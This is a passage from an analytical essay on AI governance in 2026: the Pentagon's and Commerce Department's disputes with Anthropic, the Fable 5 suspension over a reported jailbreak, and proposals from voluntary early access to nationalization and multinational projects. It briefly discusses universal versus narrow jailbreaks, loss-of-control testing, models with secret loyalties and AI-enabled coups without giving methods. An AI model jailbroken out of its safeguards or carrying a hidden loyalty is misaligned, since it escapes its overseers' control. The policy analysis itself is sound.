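The government's response to Mythos undermined its case against Anthropic. On 17 April, nine days after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion order, Amodei held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House about working together on Mythos. News outlets reported around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. The agency was therefore reportedly using Anthropic's newest model while the department's leaders argued in court that they could not trust the company.

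A defender of the Pentagon could reply that people may die if Claude refuses an order during a battle, whereas an analyst can use another tool if Mythos refuses to examine a piece of software. That difference might justify keeping Claude out of weapons, but it does not explain why Hegseth wanted it out of every system in the department.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model of the same class as Mythos. Its safeguards included passing some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

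Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad, but American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

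The government feared that someone had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on one, and officials worried that China could use it to access the model's abilities, according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026). Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, so it stood to lose from a long suspension. Its report is therefore harder to dismiss as an attempt to damage a competitor, although Amazon also develops its own AI models.

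Anthropic complied the same day, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order. The order gave no details of the danger, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic had examined a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

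The statement distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which remove most of a model's safeguards at once and open up a wide range of hacking abilities, from narrow ones, which get some forbidden help in particular circumstances. Testers from the US and British governments and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Narrow jailbreaks probably exist for every model on the market. Anthropic argued that if one of them were enough reason to withdraw a model, no company could release a new one.

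That argument is strong if Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly. A jailbreak is dangerous to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and by Anthropic's account this one gave them almost nothing. But the company had a strong financial interest in saying so, and the government did not set out its evidence in the order. Anthropic also conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It planned to make jailbreaks hard to find and to detect attacks quickly, partly by keeping customers' data for 30 days. A government that doubted this plan would have wanted to act before an attack.

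Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The government had shown that it could, in a single evening, withdraw a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used. Because the order did not explain the danger in detail, Anthropic first had to guess what to fix.

### Why the state was looser in February and stricter in June

The state wanted fewer safeguards than Anthropic in the first dispute and more in the third. These events involved one company and one administration within five months, so they can't show how governments behave in general, but they do show that neither companies nor states are always more cautious.

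The government's two positions are easier to reconcile if its main aim was an advantage over other countries. Hegseth wanted the American armed forces to have all of Claude's abilities, and the Commerce Department wanted to keep foreigners, especially China, from having them. The June order did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, although an American criminal could also misuse a jailbreak. A state with this aim will restrain a company when rivals might benefit from the company's technology, but it has much less reason to restrain its own use, even if that use endangers its citizens.

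Officials also face few consequences for being wrong, whether they are too cautious or not cautious enough. If the jailbreak was trivial, Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from the suspension. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the victims may be unable to sue.

In both disputes the government acted within days and worked out the justification later, or left it vague. Trump and Hegseth used social media to announce their bans before the Pentagon had finished the steps that the law required. Anthropic could challenge those measures in court, and it won against most of them, though getting a final ruling from Lin took six months. An export order is harder to fight, because Congress has exempted such decisions from most of the usual rules on public notice and judicial review.

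A government that had to hold a six-month hearing before acting could not respond in time if a dangerous model were already in use. But officials who can act quickly without giving reasons can also use that power against a company they dislike. Anthropic's position in June was that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

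## Proposals to change who holds advanced AI

Officials, executives and outside critics have suggested several other ways to divide control of advanced AI between companies and the state. The table shows who would have each of the four powers that make up control.

| Arrangement | Owns the model | Runs it | Decides on release | Can the state overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary early access | Company | Company | Company | No new power |
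| Amodei's proposed law | Company | Company | Company | Yes |
| Government shareholding | Company, which the state partly owns | Company | Company | Only if its shares carry special rights |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | State | Company or university | State | The state already decides |
| Full nationalization | State | State | State | The state already decides |
| Chinese steering | Company | Company | Company, with official guidance | Yes |

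### Thirty days' early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order inviting AI companies to give the government early access to the models that are best at hacking. A company can provide this access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get the model, and the company and the government can choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize any compulsory licence.

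The order lets someone outside the company see a model sooner, which makes some dangers harder to hide. It does little about the other incentives. A company that doesn't take part faces no penalty and may reach customers up to 30 days before a rival that does. Since the test covers only hacking, a model that could help design a pathogen might never qualify.

Early access also lets the state use AI models for its own purposes. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese systems.

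Companies may not feel free to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable 5. Several executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access and constant consultation, even though the order calls participation voluntary.

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, told Axios that if a model is checked just before release, everyone involved will be under pressure to finish quickly (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). She added that a company can misuse a model, or lose it to a foreign government, before releasing it. She suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter.

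### Amodei's proposed law

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's transparency law uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

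Dario Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but outlines a law to slow it down. Its five principles appear in Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
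- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control.
- Every frontier company would admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast AI improves across the whole industry.

The government could block training and internal use as well as releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

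*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the waiting period as 60 to 90 days. If a company now needs four months to build each generation of models, a 90-day wait would stretch that to seven months, and five generations would take 35 months instead of 20. The real delay would be shorter, because engineers could prepare the next training run while they waited. A company could also try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

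This law would mainly change the race between companies. If every American company faces the same delay, none falls behind the others by being careful. Amodei writes that otherwise "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. The law would also add a regulator whose consent a company might need. But a company would still earn more by releasing a model than by withholding it, and none of the five principles would make the company pay for the harm it causes. The law could not slow Chinese developers, so Amodei would combine it with tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft.

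Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on its successors, and it has moved the training of its next model from November to January. The wait is much shorter than 60 days, which suggests that a company acting alone thinks it can give up very little.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated his charge of "regulatory capture". He argues that testing and audits are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but a business that adapts many small models for its own customers cannot.

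Sacks makes a good argument against applying the rules to everyone, but Amodei's principles concern frontier models. The speed limit would also hurt the leading companies most if it applied only to models well beyond those already in use. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A law would have to cover small models to address those dangers, and it would then impose the costs Sacks describes.

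Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

### When the regulator owns shares

In June 2026 Trump said he would meet the heads of 12 or 15 AI companies to discuss giving the public a share in them. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes a value of about $42.6 billion for that stake. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that Altman's idea was for all the leading AI companies to give 5% to American public funds. Senator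 Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half.

A state that profits from a company may regulate it less strictly, a concern that *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost a 5% owner about $4.3 billion and a 50% owner about $43 billion.

The government already profits from AI companies, though, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake would raise its share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. If the tax hasn't made regulators lenient, another four cents probably won't either. Sanders's plan would raise the government's share much more, to about 60 cents.

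The Treasury collects tax from whichever company succeeds, but shares in OpenAI pay only if OpenAI succeeds, so their owner has a reason to favour it over competitors. Altman's version would reduce favouritism among today's leading companies but could increase favouritism towards them over newcomers. If the government paid the dividends directly to citizens, voters would also notice when a regulator's delay made their payments smaller. Officials sold USEC despite warnings about Russian uranium, which suggests that even a one-off payment can distort a decision about safety.

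A government stake would not by itself make a company more careful. The US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. At US Steel, it instead received a single special share that lets the president veto certain decisions. A similar share in an AI company could carry a veto over releases and pay no dividend, which would give the state control without the conflict of interest that dividends create.

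The company would still not bear most of the harm from a disaster. Techdirt asks who would bear the losses if AI companies' inflated valuations fell. A government that owned part of a company would have another reason to rescue it if it were failing, which would weaken the company's incentive to avoid failure.

### Los Alamos and the hired operator

Under a contractor-operated arrangement, the state would own the models and computers and pay a company to run them. Los Alamos has worked this way since 1943. The federal government owns the land, buildings and plutonium. The University of California ran the laboratory alone until 2006, when a company formed by the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other firms took over. Triad, which belongs to the University of California, the Texas A&M system and the research nonprofit Battelle, has run it since 2018.

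The operator hires the scientists and manages the work for a fee. It doesn't sell weapons, so it gains nothing from a larger market, and it has no say in whether anyone uses them. It also has little to fear from lawsuits, because the government promises to pay the damages from a nuclear accident.

Reviews of the laboratory have repeatedly found safety problems. In July 2004 the director stopped most work after a laser injured a student's eye and two classified disks seemed to be missing. Investigators later concluded the disks had never existed. In 2011 technicians put eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, although plutonium can start a chain reaction if too much is close together. The laboratory was short of the specialists who prevent such accidents. In 2013 the director halted work in the main plutonium building, and some of that work did not resume for about three years.

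The most expensive failure happened at an underground repository in southern New Mexico, where a drum of nuclear waste burst in February 2014. Los Alamos had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The accident exposed about 20 workers to low doses of radiation and closed the site for almost three years. Department of Energy investigators concluded that proper procedures at Los Alamos would have prevented it. They also criticized the department's own local office for supervising the work badly.

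The department cut the operator's fee for that year by about 90%, to roughly $6 million, and later gave the contract to Triad. Losing the contract was a serious penalty for a business, but the federal government paid for the clean-up and agreed to spend more than $70 million on projects in New Mexico to settle the state's claims.

An outside regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission might have noticed the faults earlier, but at Los Alamos the Department of Energy supervises its own contractor. An independent board that Congress created in 1988 can inspect the site and make recommendations, but the department can reject them.

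If the state hired Anthropic or OpenAI on these terms, the company would no longer profit from each release or race its American competitors for customers. It might also fear lawsuits less. The state would decide how to use the models, and the Pentagon's demands in February 2026 suggest it might want fewer safeguards than the company would choose.

A state that owns advanced AI could still have more than one team building it. In 1952 the US government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, and scientists at each laboratory came to review the other's designs. Two AI laboratories could check each other in the same way, as long as their staff did not all make the same mistakes.

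### Taking the companies over

*Nationalization* means that a state takes ownership of a private company. Altman has remarked that a government project might have been a better way to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work people can. A government that had started alone would have had no commercial rivals, whereas nationalization now would mean taking over several existing companies.

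In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the American left to demand that the government confiscate AI companies without compensating their owners. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men control. Outsiders cannot see into these companies, so they cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to attract investors. Ackerman argues that in either case the question is who governs the country. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

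Ackerman is right that most people who would bear the risk have no say in it. His criticism of Anthropic's draft bill is less fair. The bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries would determine only whether regulators could block a model, but he reads it as permission to cause up to that many.

The legal route he proposes is also weak. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', but Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026. That sum would pay for more than two and a half years of the safety spending that Jones's work supports.

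Confiscation could make the technology more dangerous in the short run. Many employees hold shares that would become worthless, and if they left, the government would have powerful models but few people who understood how to control them. Ackerman distrusts the "Security State", yet nationalization would give the president direct ownership of the models.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Thierer argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that under public ownership officials would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He also counts government shareholdings and profit-sharing as nationalization, and expects all of these to harm innovation and free speech. He prefers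 broad taxes and general regulation.

Thierer's economic argument is somewhat weaker for a technology whose makers are asking to slow down. Slower innovation is a serious drawback for an ordinary product, but here it may be part of the benefit. His concern about free speech is as strong as ever, because a government that owned the main AI systems could influence what hundreds of millions of people read and write.

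Nationalization would remove the profit incentive and replace shareholders with a state whose citizens have far more to lose. It would not end the race with China, and sovereign immunity and classification would help shield the state from lawsuits and public scrutiny.

According to the Cairo Review, a sudden takeover is unlikely. It is more likely that there will be *soft nationalization*, in which the state gains more and more authority over a company that stays privately owned. The government would first demand information about training and incidents, then require its permission for some uses, and later bring the company into classified work and tell it to give official customers priority. Outright seizure would follow only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. The triggers might include a model with alarming new abilities, a major training run that officials learned about too late,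 military dependence on AI or a Chinese breakthrough.

This gradual route avoids paying $852 billion, but it doesn't require anyone to decide openly who is responsible. The Cairo Review observes that officials, AI companies and cloud providers improvised the response to Fable 5. If something goes wrong, a company that followed informal instructions can blame the state, and the state can answer that the company made the decision.

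### How China steers its companies

China's government could take over a leading AI company more easily than America's could, but it has less need to. It can influence private developers by deciding who gets computing power and public contracts. It also registers models, reviews companies' security and issues guidance that managers can hardly ignore. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering".

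State ownership might even weaken the government's position. Chinese developers depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A state laboratory whose best researchers left could fall behind even with plenty of chips. According to The Cairo Review, Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, a model caused a serious incident, or a crisis arose over Taiwan. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licences and compulsory access.

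Steering lets the state restrain every domestic company at once, which helps curb a commercial race between them. But the companies still seek profit, and the state has its own reason to hurry them because it wants them to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. No independent court or newspaper can expose officials who give reckless instructions.

The American and Chinese governments also watch each other. Chinese analysts interpreted the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that Washington will not let a company's safety rules limit the armed forces. American analysts often assume that Chinese companies already effectively belong to the state. Safety measures taken by either government can therefore look like preparations for an arms race.

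### One Western project

Nationalizing the companies separately would leave several projects, and some people favor merging them into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two options and considers three main effects.

Merging Western AI projects into one could reduce racing because the merged project would have no Western competitor, although teams inside it might still compete. But competition can also improve safety, for example when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Regulation could slow separate projects without merging them, so the gain from a merger may be modest.

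Merging American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are 24 months from AGI and Chinese companies are 30 months away, a lead of six months. If pooling American chips cuts 24 months to 20, the lead grows to ten months, and the merged project could use some of that time for safety work. But China might respond by pooling its own chips. If that cut its time by the same proportion, from 30 months to 25, the American lead would shrink to five months and both countries would reach AGI sooner, even though the merger had worked as planned.

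Merging the projects could make theft harder, because there would be fewer security systems to break into and the government could help protect them. But a large project employs many people in many buildings, and its importance would attract more determined spies. Forethought thinks a merger would probably make theft harder for most groups but might not stop China, which would try harder. The government could instead require strong security at several private companies without merging them.

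Forethought is most worried that the project would concentrate power and make an AI-enabled coup easier. With no competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outside experts could spot a model with a secret loyalty. It would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, because the president would have only one project to deal with.

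Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that merging the projects would be good. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because the extra risk from concentrated power would outweigh benefits that may be small.

Events since then support both sides. Forethought's argument against merging relied partly on regulation being able to control a race between companies. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. If that continues, separate projects look more dangerous than Forethought assumed. But the government tried in 2026 to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which makes a single project under its authority look more dangerous too.

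### A project run by several democracies

A group of democracies could run the project together, so that no single president or chief executive controlled it. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat as a model. The United States and ten other countries set up this satellite organization in 1964, when America had the best technology and the others wanted to share it. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes. Major decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held, so the Americans could block any of these decisions but needed support from some partners to pass one.

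Applied to AI, such a rule would make a risky launch harder than it would be if one government were in control. The voting rules would need to make stopping easier than launching, because a group that needs a large majority to shut down a dangerous model might act too late.

A larger group would also bear more of the loss from a catastrophe. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. Adding the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia raises the share to about 13%, and adding India raises it to about 31%. In the worked example that counted the loss in lives, the United States received half the benefit and accepted a 12.5% risk of disaster. If the group that includes India received 80% of the benefit, it should accept a risk of only about 2.6%. Most of humanity would still be outside the group, and China might consider it as threatening as an American project.

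The main difficulty is making partners' rights last. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed in Quebec that neither would use an atomic bomb against another country without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. But the factories and most of the scientists were in America, and Congress ended most of the cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. Partners in an AI project with all its computers in the United States could lose their rights in the same way. Spreading the computers across several countries would make it harder for one country to take over the project, but it would also give thieves more places to attack.

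### Safeguards for a single American project

If the US government merged the companies anyway, it could limit what the merged project was allowed to do. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, so that the public would not depend on one seller. The law could restrict the project's right to earn money and bar it from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. It could also require the project to be open about what its models can do and how dangerous they are, and keep it at some distance from the rest of the government.

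These rules address concentrated power and secrecy. They would not give the project a reason to spend more on safety, or protect it from a president determined to beat China. Forethought also doubts that the rules would last, and asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. A monopoly that treats its customers badly cannot lose them to a competitor, so its good behaviour depends on officials continuing to enforce the rules.

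Some safeguards would be harder to remove than others. A president could cancel a promise of openness in a day, but would have more trouble closing a second laboratory that already had its own computers and staff. Before letting anyone merge the companies, Congress could fund that laboratory, give its scientists the right to inspect the main project's models, and consent to lawsuits over the project's accidents. Congress would have much less bargaining power once the project held the country's only advanced AI.
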